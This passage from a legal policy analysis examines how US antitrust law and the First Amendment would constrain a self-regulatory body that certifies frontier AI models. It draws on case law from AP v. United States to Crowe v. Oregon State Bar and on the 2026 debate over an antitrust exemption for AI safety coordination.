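Thomas sees certificates and a registry as near-term measures. For the long run, he favors an idea from Google's white paper that each country test its own firms' models and accept other countries' approvals. For example, France would test Mistral's next model, and American hosts could then offer it without a second test.

This would give the testing to the government with the most power over the developer. A government can order a domestic company to open its files, and its own citizens can get security clearances. The developer also would not have to send an unreleased model to a dozen foreign agencies, each of which might leak it.

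Countries have difficulty trusting each other's regulators. The PCAOB refused to let Chinese officials decide which audit papers its inspectors could see, and Congress would be unlikely to accept a Chinese agency's word that a Chinese model is safe. Even an honest agency may be lenient with a national champion. Countries would need common tests, and each would need the right to repeat a test or suspend its recognition of another country's results. The former American regulator Tom Wheeler notes that international standards bodies in banking and finance worked because countries that ignored them faced penalties.

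Close allies are the obvious place to start, but their cooperation has been uneven. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to give Britain's AISI their new models before release. It dropped the request in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The EU is seeking a global agreement on AI and has raised it in the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Uuk reports that European officials hope the Democrats' victory in Congress will make the United States more willing to agree.

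Recognition would work differently for open and closed models. If France approved a closed model and the United States later found a dangerous flaw, the developer could still fix or withdraw the model. If the model was open, American testers could check the weights without asking France, but anyone could already download the model. An agreement on open models would therefore have to give other countries a chance to object before release.

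## Antitrust limits on an incumbent-run body that controls entry

Cloud providers and model hosts could make a holdout join an SRO by refusing to serve it, but an agreement to refuse may be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the country's main antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A provider can usually decide on its own to turn away a customer, but companies that agree to do so together, especially at the request of the customer's competitors, may be taking part in a group boycott.

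Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal per se, so companies can't defend them by showing good reasons or harmless effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", asking whether the agreement does competition more harm than good. A boycott can fall under either approach. A company that wins its case collects three times its loss, so a startup that lost $20 million could claim $60 million and collect all of it from any one of the companies that took part in the agreement.

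### Control of something competitors need

The leading case on membership is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Associated Press et al. v. United States* (1945). More than 1,200 newspapers belonged to the Associated Press (AP), which collected news and shared it among them. No member could sell its news to an outsider. A paper that AP did not admit therefore got no news from AP or from 1,179 daily papers that together had 83% of the country's English-language daily circulation.

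AP's board could admit a newspaper at no charge if it competed with no existing member. If a competing member objected, the applicant needed a majority vote of the members. It also had to give up any exclusive news contracts and pay 10% of everything that members in its field had paid AP since 1900. A new morning paper in New York would have owed $1,432,142.73.

The Court held that these rules were illegal on their face, even though other news agencies existed and some papers managed without AP. Good motives would not have made them lawful. Competitors could not legalize a boycott by using a "membership device". The Court also objected to a private "extra-governmental agency" that made rules for an industry and punished those who broke them.

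AP could still limit admission afterward, but members could have no say over the terms for their own competitors, and AP could not consider how a new member would affect competition. The Court declined to condemn the ban on selling news to outsiders when taken on its own. This suggests that a rule requiring members to deal only with each other is safer when any qualified firm can join on equal terms, although the government had argued the case on narrow facts.

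An incumbent-run body has more freedom to exclude firms when they can compete without it. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), about 100 office-supply retailers owned a cooperative that bought goods for them. They expelled Pacific Stationery without a hearing. Pacific could still buy from the cooperative at the members' prices, but it lost its share of the yearly profits. The Supreme Court held that an expulsion like this is not illegal per se unless the cooperative has market power or exclusive access to something essential for competing. By the same reasoning, an AI safety certificate that customers ignore would raise few antitrust problems, while one that every large cloud provider demands would be much more like access to AP's news.

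### A safety reason that evidence supports

Trade associations often test products, which helps buyers learn which ones are safe. This testing raises antitrust problems when competitors control the test and suppliers enforce the result, as a maker of gas heaters alleged in *Radiant Burners, Inc v. Peoples Gas Light and Coke Company* (1961).

The American Gas Association gave a seal of approval to burners that passed its tests. Radiant Burners submitted its burner twice and never got the seal. The company claimed that its burner was safer and more efficient than approved ones. It also alleged that the association had no objective standards and let competitors influence the tests. Gas companies in the association refused to supply gas for the burner, so customers had no reason to buy it.

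Two lower courts dismissed the case, partly because the company had not alleged any wider harm to the public. The Supreme Court reinstated it. The Court held that if the allegations were true, the refusal to supply gas was the kind of restraint the Sherman Act forbids, and that the company did not have to show that the public had lost a superior product. The Court did not decide whether the burner was safe.

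*Allied Tube* (1988) shows how competitors can capture a safety standard while following the rules. The National Fire Protection Association publishes an electrical code that many state and local governments adopt as law. In 1980 the association was considering whether to approve plastic conduit, the tubing that carries wires through walls. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. Allied, the largest of these manufacturers, recruited 155 of the 230, including relatives of employees and staff who had nothing to do with electrical products.

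A jury awarded a plastic conduit maker $3.8 million in damages, before the tripling that antitrust law requires. Allied argued that it had only been trying to influence the governments that adopt the code, and that antitrust law allows such lobbying. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because Allied had used its vote in a private body made up partly of market participants. The Court accepted that private safety standards can help competition if they rest on expert judgment and the body's procedures keep interested members from biasing the result.

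A safety argument also fails if it amounts to saying that competition itself is dangerous. The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to consider that defense. An AI body may therefore explain that a model failed a test of whether it would help with cyberattacks, but it can't defend a boycott by arguing that AI would be safer with fewer developers.

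### Fair procedure

Harold Silver ran two securities firms in Dallas that were NASD members but did not belong to the New York Stock Exchange. They relied on private telephone wires to other dealers for current prices. Ten Exchange members had agreed to connect one of Silver's firms, and the Exchange gave temporary approval in 1958. In February 1959, it ordered its members to disconnect the wires. Silver wrote, telephoned and traveled to New York to ask why, but the Exchange told him it did not disclose its reasons. One of his firms soon stopped operating.

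In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court said that Exchange members who cut off nonmember firms on the Exchange's orders were taking part in a group boycott, which would normally be illegal per se. Following orders was no defense, because the members had agreed to obey the Exchange when they joined. A self-regulatory organization whose members promise in advance to shun certain firms has the same problem.

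Unlike AP, the Exchange could defend a disconnection as self-regulation, because under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 Congress expected exchanges to police their members, including some of their dealings with outsiders. The Court held that the Act did not justify this disconnection, because Silver had asked for notice and a hearing and received neither.

A hearing alone does not make a boycott lawful. In *Northwest Wholesale*, the Court explained that procedure had been decisive in Silver's case because the Exchange was claiming protection under a statute. Pacific's lack of a hearing did not by itself make its expulsion illegal. Written reasons and an appeal are still useful to a body that has no such statute, because they help it prove that it acted for safety rather than to remove a competitor.

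### Active government supervision

An official body that competitors control is not necessarily exempt from antitrust law. North Carolina's dental board was a state agency with eight members, six of whom were practicing dentists chosen by other dentists. When people without dental licenses began whitening teeth at lower prices, dentists complained, mostly about the prices. State law did not say whether whitening counted as dentistry, but the board sent at least 47 letters telling the newcomers to stop, and they did.

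The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, brought a case against North Carolina's dental board. Antitrust law generally lets states replace competition with regulation, but in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a board controlled by active market participants gets this protection only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must actually review the substance of the board's decisions, must be able to veto or change them, and cannot be a competitor itself.

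The ruling would matter directly if California or New York handed AI certification to a body dominated by developers. A federal SRO would need a different legal basis, but courts have looked for real supervision of federal SROs too.

### When a federal statute displaces antitrust law

Congress can expressly exempt conduct from antitrust law. If it doesn't, a court may still find that a regulatory statute displaces antitrust law, which is called implied immunity, but courts are reluctant to do so. The Silver decision allowed it only where necessary to make the securities law work, and then "only to the minimum extent necessary". A later opinion published by FindLaw repeats that wording.

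The stock exchanges met that test in 1975 in *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange, Inc.* They had long fixed the minimum commissions that brokers charged, which would normally be price fixing. The Supreme Court held that Congress had left supervision of these rates to the SEC. The SEC had actively used that power, so an antitrust ban would have interfered with its work.

*Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007) extended this reasoning to banks accused of behavior that the SEC itself disapproved of. Investors alleged that ten banks selling newly issued technology shares had conspired to make buyers pay inflated commissions or buy more shares later at higher prices. The Supreme Court blocked the antitrust case after considering four points:

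- whether the securities regulator had authority over the conduct
- whether it had used that authority
- whether applying both sets of laws risked conflicting rules
- whether the conduct was central to what securities law regulates

The third point mattered because banks may lawfully do many things that resemble what the investors alleged. Juries in different courts might have punished behavior that the SEC allowed, and banks might have given up useful cooperation to avoid liability.

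An SRO that receives this protection gives up some freedom in return. A securities association must get the SEC's approval for its rules and avoid unnecessary burdens on competition. When it disciplines a member, it must tell the member the charges, let it answer them, and keep a record. For the power grid, Congress told FERC to give weight to NERC's technical expertise but not to defer to it about a standard's effect on competition. An AI statute could copy that division, since a supervising agency might lack the industry's technical knowledge but can judge whether a rule keeps out competitors.

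### An invented case: the startup that cannot get certified

Suppose three large developers start a safety body, choose its board and staff its testing committee. The three largest cloud providers join as associate members and promise to serve only certified developers. A startup asks the body to certify a model whose weights it plans to publish. The body refuses, saying that nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, and gives no test results. It has already certified an open-weight model with similar abilities from one of the three founding developers. The cloud providers cancel the startup's contracts, and the startup loses $20 million.

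*Without a statute*, the startup would probably win. The providers' promise is an agreement, like the Exchange members' promise. The startup can't easily train its next model elsewhere, because few other companies have enough chips. It needs computing power as Radiant Burners needed gas. The concern about recalling open models is real, but the body did not apply it to its own founder, and it offered no evidence or appeal. The startup could therefore claim $60 million from the founders and the cloud providers.

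The startup's case would be weaker if a dozen smaller providers could do the work at a similar price, because the body would then not control anything essential. Pacific Stationery faced the same difficulty. The case would also be weaker if outside experts had tested every applicant in the same way and found that the startup's model gave unusual help with biological weapons. The body would be safest if it published its results and let each provider decide alone whether to serve the startup. But a provider acting alone may prefer to keep the customer, so the body would have less power over holdouts.

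Suppose Congress passes a statute that requires a certificate before deployment and gives a federal agency power to approve the body's rules and review its refusals. The startup can appeal to the agency, which could order certification because the body had treated a founder's model differently. If the agency upheld the refusal after a real review, a court would probably dismiss an antitrust claim about it, because the agency would have used its authority over certification and a jury might otherwise punish the body for enforcing a rule the agency had approved.

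If the statute bars cloud providers from hosting uncertified models, they are obeying the law when they refuse to host the startup's model. But if it does not mention training, their agreement to deny the startup chips for its next model goes further than Congress required, and a court could judge that agreement as if there were no statute. Congress would therefore have to specify which services a gatekeeper must refuse. An express antitrust exemption would also be more reliable than an implied one, because *Credit Suisse* concerned securities law and courts might not extend it to AI.

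### The 2026 dispute over an exemption

Antitrust law entered the public debate over AI on September 12, 2026, when Amodei called on developers to slow down. His proposal included a narrow antitrust waiver so that frontier laboratories could coordinate on safety standards, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broader exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

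The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both new regulation and an antitrust exemption. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said, as quoted by Mondaq. He meant that the leading developers could write costly rules that keep competitors out while gaining permission to coordinate with one another. Ferguson is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026), so his view may affect what the administration proposes next.

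Stanley Woodward, who headed the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, also thought existing law left enough room for work on safety. He said any frontier laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting". The department was reportedly considering new guidance.

Officials from the previous administration agreed that the companies needed no exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who had led the Antitrust Division, said that real collaboration on safety needs none "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work". Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, said that existing laws covered dangerous products and made no exception for AI. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse.

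OpenAI did not think its current talks with Anthropic and Google required an antitrust waiver, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Those talks appeared to be about safety cooperation, not a general slowdown. But the Moroccan news site Le360 reported that even an oversight body created by the industry alone would need a law to avoid accusations of running a cartel.

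The companies' best argument for legal protection is that friendly officials can't stop others from suing. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports a new lawsuit over alleged coordination among leading developers to slow AI progress. The Justice Department issues guidance on when it is likely to sue. A judge may find that guidance persuasive, but it does not bind state officials or private plaintiffs.

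The federal guidelines on collaboration between competitors dated from 2000, and the Biden administration withdrew them in December 2024. The antitrust agencies asked for comments on a replacement but had not issued one by July 2026, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. No guidance specific to AI safety appears to have followed by mid-November.

That month, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published antitrust experts' views on whether AI companies needed special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would help. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. One expert pointed to industries that had used safety as an excuse for standards that harmed competition. Another cited the engineers' case and warned that agencies have neither the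 authority nor the expertise to trade off competition against safety.

Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a much narrower antitrust exemption. It would let developers share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. The proposal has reportedly become part of the annual defense bill. As described, it would not protect a body that refuses to certify a competitor.

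### Testing together and slowing down together

Much of this disagreement comes from using the word "coordination" for activities that carry different risks. A 2014 policy statement from the FTC and the Justice Department said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. Warning a competitor about a way to bypass a model's safeguards is similar. But an agreement on when to release models affects what customers can buy. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could see an agreement to slow development as a limit on output.

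The following table applies these principles to agreements that three leading developers might make without a statute. No court has ruled on any of these agreements.

| Agreement | Likely antitrust risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Warn one another about a newly found flaw | Low | It shares technical facts and leaves each company free to act |
| Develop a common safety test | Low to moderate | It can inform buyers, but the developers might design it to favor their own models |
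| Release no model that fails the test | Moderate to high | It restricts products, though for a reason that evidence can support |
| Release no new model before March | High | It removes competition over timing, even for models that pass |
| Increase training compute by no more than half each year | High | It limits how fast each company can improve its products |

The companies should also be careful about what they reveal during joint testing. A test report may need to describe a dangerous ability, but it rarely needs to include a product's planned price or launch date.

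Supporters of a slowdown reply that even with a common test, competition would still push each company to move too fast. This is a coherent argument for legislation, but in court it would meet the same objection as the engineers' claim that competitive bidding is unsafe. A company may still slow down on its own, as Anthropic has. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wants companies to rely on such individual decisions, but Le360 considers them unlikely because investors have put so much money into the leading developers.

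Existing law offers partial protection for joint work. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint research and standard setting under the rule of reason. If the participants notify the government, the Act can also limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. For standard setting, however, this limit generally protects the standards body but not the competitors who take part in its decisions. A voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act would give the companies a stronger defense.

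A statute could instead let a federal agency control the pace of development directly, as Amodei's November principles would. Developers would then follow a schedule set by the government, so they would not need to agree on one among themselves.

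## Compelled membership and the First Amendment

Even if Congress solved the antitrust problem, a developer that did not want to join an AI SRO could challenge the law under the First Amendment to the U.S. Constitution. The amendment stops the government from restricting speech. Courts read it as also protecting a right to join with others in order to speak, and a right not to. A law that makes a company join and fund an organization whose public statements it rejects may violate the right not to associate.

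Suppose a statute makes a developer join an SRO and pay it $8 million a year. The developer's chief executive thinks warnings about AI catastrophe are exaggerated. The SRO then publishes a report saying AI could kill millions of people, and asks Congress to slow development. The developer has helped pay for the report, and readers may assume the developer agrees with it.

The First Amendment limits only the government, so a voluntary body such as SAFA would not raise this problem. Some also object that Congress may not hand government power to a private body, and *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (Morgan, 2026) argues that officials with such power must be appointed as the Constitution requires. Both objections are separate from the First Amendment problem.

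### Bar associations and the test of relevance

Most of the case law on compelled membership involves lawyers. In 2021, 31 states and Washington, D.C., required lawyers to join a bar association, according to the ABA Journal's *Mandatory bar in Texas violates lawyers' First Amendment rights, 5th Circuit rules*. Many of these associations help regulate the profession, and some also lobby or publish opinions.

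In *Lathrop v. Donohue* (1961), a Wisconsin lawyer objected to joining a bar that lobbied the state legislature. Seven Supreme Court justices ruled against him, although no opinion won a majority. Under the leading opinion, a state may make lawyers share the cost of improving their profession, even if the bar does some lobbying. Judge Friedland explains in *Crowe v. Oregon State Bar* (2024) that the opinion dealt only with forced payment and rested on the assumption that all the bar's activities served the profession.

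*Keller v. State Bar of California* (1990) set the test that courts still use. A bar may spend compulsory dues on activities that are "germane", meaning reasonably related to regulating lawyers or improving legal services. At the extremes, the Court said, dues may pay for disciplining lawyers but not for campaigning for gun control or a freeze on nuclear weapons. A bar can still run an unrelated campaign if it has a fair way to refund the share paid by objecting members. The Court did not decide whether a state may force a lawyer to belong to a bar that runs such campaigns.

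*Keller* drew on a 1977 decision that let public employees' unions charge nonmembers for collective bargaining but not for politics. The Court overruled that decision 5–4 in *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018). Mark Janus, an Illinois state employee, had to pay about $45 a month to a union he had not joined. The Court held that government employees cannot be made to pay a union without their consent, because even bargaining over public wages is speech about how the government spends money.

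The Court did not overrule *Keller*, so lower courts must still follow it. But one appeals court has said that *Keller* now rests on "moth-eaten foundations", as Judge Smith recalls in *Boudreaux v. Louisiana State Bar Association* (2023). The Supreme Court could later extend *Janus* to bar associations, and perhaps to SROs.

### Two appeals courts disagree

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, applies *Keller* strictly. *McDonald v. Longley* (2021) concerned the State Bar of Texas, which had supported bills to redefine marriage and to help low-income Texans (Curriden, 2021, *Some Texas Bar's Lobbying Efforts Violated Constitutional Rights of Bar Members*). The court found some of the bar's work germane, including its diversity programs, but not its lobbying on laws unrelated to the profession. It held that Texas could not make the objecting lawyers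 join or pay while the bar did work that was not germane.

Six days later, the Louisiana bar suspended its lobbying, which had included positions on executions, guns in schools and the licensing of midwives. Randy Boudreaux, a Louisiana lawyer, continued his lawsuit over what the bar still published. In 2023 the Fifth Circuit found most of this material germane but objected to a tweet about student loans and a rainbow flag that linked to a history article (600 Camp's *More Bar Wars* (2023) quotes the passage). The bar had also tweeted about the health benefits of walnuts. The court did not want a compulsory bar to become a "mandatory news mouthpiece" (quoted in ABA Journal's *Mandatory bar violated First Amendment by posting rainbow flag, wellness advice*), but its order protected only Boudreaux.

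The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, first asks whether anyone would think the member agreed with the organization's statements. In April 2018, the Oregon State Bar's magazine printed a statement by its officers condemning white nationalism. On the facing page, seven voluntary lawyers' associations criticized President Trump by name. A single green border surrounded both statements. Daniel Crowe, a member, objected, and the bar refunded his share of the issue's cost, with interest. In 2021, the court held that the refund had settled his free-speech claim but not his claim about compelled membership.

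In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit ruled for Crowe on membership too. Judge Friedland observes that belonging to a library or to Costco usually doesn't reveal a person's opinions, and that belonging to a bar usually shows only that a lawyer has a license. But the Oregon officers had written as "we" and implied that all members agreed with them. They had also appeared to adopt the other associations' statement, parts of which had little to do with the justice system, and the combination violated Crowe's rights. A note saying that the officers did not speak for every member would have prevented the violation.

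Both courts allow compulsory membership if a bar does only germane work, but they disagree about a bar that also does other work. In the Fifth Circuit, a few posts about healthy eating can be enough for an objecting lawyer to win. The Ninth Circuit does not consider such posts enough, because readers would not take a health tip as every lawyer's opinion. Crowe asked the Supreme Court to resolve the conflict and reconsider *Keller*. The Court declined on June 30, 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Crowe v. State Bar of Oregon*, and both approaches stayed in place.

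### Farmers who had to pay for advertising

The bar cases concern individuals, but frontier developers are companies. The Supreme Court has considered businesses in three cases about farm products, whose producers often have to pay for joint advertising.

In *Glickman v. Wileman Brothers & Elliott* (1997), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that California producers of peaches, plums and nectarines could be required to fund advertisements for their fruit. A federal program already regulated how they marketed their fruit, so the Court treated the advertising as part of a wider economic program. The producers could still say what they liked, and the advertisements took no political position.

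In *United States v. United Foods* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled six to three for a mushroom company that had been required to help pay for advertisements promoting mushrooms in general. The company wanted to tell customers that its own mushrooms were better than other companies'. The federal mushroom program did little besides advertise, so the payments did not support any wider regulation. Under the decision, a business can have a First Amendment claim even when the speech it must fund is only commercial.

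In *Johanns v. Livestock Marketing Association* (2005), the Supreme Court upheld, by six votes to three, a mandatory fee on cattle producers. They paid $1 per animal toward promotions that included the slogan "Beef. It's What's for Dinner." The Court held that the advertisements were government speech because Congress had set the general message and the secretary of agriculture could reject any word. People have no general right to avoid funding government speech, since taxes pay for many policies that taxpayers dislike. But the Court left open a challenge by a producer who could show that the public would attribute the advertisements to that producer.

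An AI SRO that tests models and examines companies would resemble the fruit program more than the mushroom program, because most of its budget would pay for regulation. But it could not rely on *Glickman* to defend a statement about AI risk, because that subject is much more political than fruit.

### The ruling on FINRA

At least one court has ruled on this claim against an SRO. Alpine, the brokerage whose expulsion the D.C. Circuit later delayed, and an affiliated firm sued FINRA, arguing among other things that the duty to join violated their right not to associate. Judge Howell (2023) refused to halt FINRA's proceedings in *Scottsdale Capital Advisors Corporation v. Financial Industry Regulatory Authority*, partly because she thought the claim would probably fail. In her view, the interest in protecting investors by holding all brokers to common standards outweighed any right the firms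 had to stay out.

Howell also applied the *Keller* test to FINRA's fees. The firms had criticized FINRA's budget and executive pay but had not shown that it spent money on anything unrelated to its work.

That ruling was preliminary. In April 2026 Howell dismissed the whole suit, including the First Amendment claim (AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*). One of Alpine's lawyers said the firm would appeal to the D.C. Circuit (Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*). Howell's decisions concern only FINRA and do not bind a judge who hears a similar claim against the National Futures Association or an AI body.

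An AI developer could have a stronger case than Alpine if it could point to a particular report or campaign that it rejected. It could also argue that the government has a less restrictive alternative to compulsory membership, which Howell's 2023 opinion did not discuss. When compulsory membership burdens a member's speech, the government must normally show that no significantly less restrictive arrangement would serve its purpose. Until 1983, brokers had such an arrangement in direct SEC supervision under SECO. The government could answer that SECO duplicated the NASD's work, but it would need a comparable reason why an AI developer must be a member rather than simply obey the rules.

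### An AI body that tests models and also lobbies

For an AI SRO, the equivalent of regulating lawyers would be whatever task Congress gave it. The following table assumes that the task is to test frontier models and enforce safety rules. No court has ruled on any of these activities.

| What the SRO does | Is it germane? | Likely result in the Fifth Circuit | Likely result in the Ninth Circuit |
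|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes how often tested models helped with a simulated cyberattack | Yes | Lawful | Lawful |
| Asks Congress for power to test models used only inside a company | Probably | Probably lawful | Probably lawful |
| Calls for slower AI development | Disputed | Unlawful if not germane | Unlawful if not germane and readers attribute it to members |
| Lobbies for payments to workers who lose their jobs to AI | Probably not | Probably unlawful | Depends on whether readers attribute it to members |
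| Posts advice on healthy eating | No | Unlawful | Lawful |

The call for slower development is the hardest case. The SRO could argue that its testing reveals dangers the public does not see, and that explaining them is part of its job. It could cite *Gardner v. State Bar of Nevada*, a 2002 Ninth Circuit decision. The Nevada bar had run a campaign to persuade the public that lawyers were not cheats and worked for everyone. A member objected that lawyers should serve their clients, not everyone. The court agreed that the public might connect him with the campaign, but found the campaign germane because the bar had a strong interest in explaining what lawyers do.

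A developer would reply that testing a model is different from deciding how fast the whole industry should move. That argument seems stronger if Congress gave the SRO power only over testing. If the statute also told the SRO to advise on the pace of development, the same report would be much easier to defend. But a very broad statutory purpose would not make every statement lawful, because Congress would still have to justify forcing companies to join for that purpose.

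The small number of frontier developers makes the Ninth Circuit's test harder for an SRO to pass. Few readers would assume that a particular lawyer agreed with a bar with thousands of members. But if an SRO with six members says "frontier developers believe", it has practically named all six. In 1992 another appeals court ruled against a New York advocacy group that claimed to represent every student who paid a compulsory university fee. An SRO that presents its views as the industry's would be claiming to speak for its members in much the same way.

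### Designs that lower the risk

*Government control of the message* offers strong protection from First Amendment claims about compelled funding. If the supervising agency set the SRO's message and approved each publication, as in the beef program, the SRO could argue that the government was speaking. But the SRO could then publish little that the administration disliked, and perhaps none of the warnings about AI that Trump calls hoaxes. Its reports would also have to avoid suggesting that individual developers agreed with them.

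*Refunds* leave the SRO free to speak. In Louisiana, a lawyer has 45 days to object to how the bar spends dues. The bar sets aside the lawyer's share of the disputed spending and has 60 days to refund it or send the dispute to arbitration. If an AI SRO spent $1 million of a $50 million budget on lobbying, a developer that paid $8 million could recover 2% of its payment, or $160,000. The SRO would have to tell members how it spent their money, because the Fifth Circuit rejected the Texas bar's procedure partly for giving no such breakdown. Refunds deal only with payment, though, so a developer could still object to being a member, as Crowe did.

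*A disclaimer* would take very little effort. The SRO could state on every report that its staff wrote it and that members may disagree, and it could publish members' dissents. This would probably defeat most membership claims in the Ninth Circuit, but it would not help in the Fifth Circuit if the report was not germane.

*Separating regulation from advocacy* works in both circuits. The Fifth Circuit gave Texas several options, quoted in 600 Camp's *First Amendment and Bar Dues*. The bar could stop its unrelated activities, the state could regulate lawyers itself and leave the bar voluntary, as New York does, or it could adopt a mixed system like California's. An AI SRO could likewise test models and enforce rules while a voluntary trade association lobbied.

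The drawback is that Congress might hear less from the people who know most about the tests. Louisiana's supreme court adopted a compromise that lets the bar answer legislators' requests for information and take positions on a short list of subjects, such as court procedure and the legal profession. The bar's board must approve each position in advance, and the bar must then publish it to members. An AI statute could similarly list model testing and incident reporting as permitted subjects.

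*Registration without membership*, as used on the power grid, does the most to remove the objection to compelled association. California has made a similar change for lawyers by calling them "licensees" instead of members. A registered developer required to help fund the SRO could still object to paying for unrelated lobbying, so the SRO would need to avoid such lobbying or offer refunds.

Congress could let every registered developer vote for the industry's representatives without making any developer a member of the SRO. Small developers would then still have the vote that Thomas wants them to have. A developer that wanted no part in the SRO could decline to vote, but it would still have to submit its models for testing.
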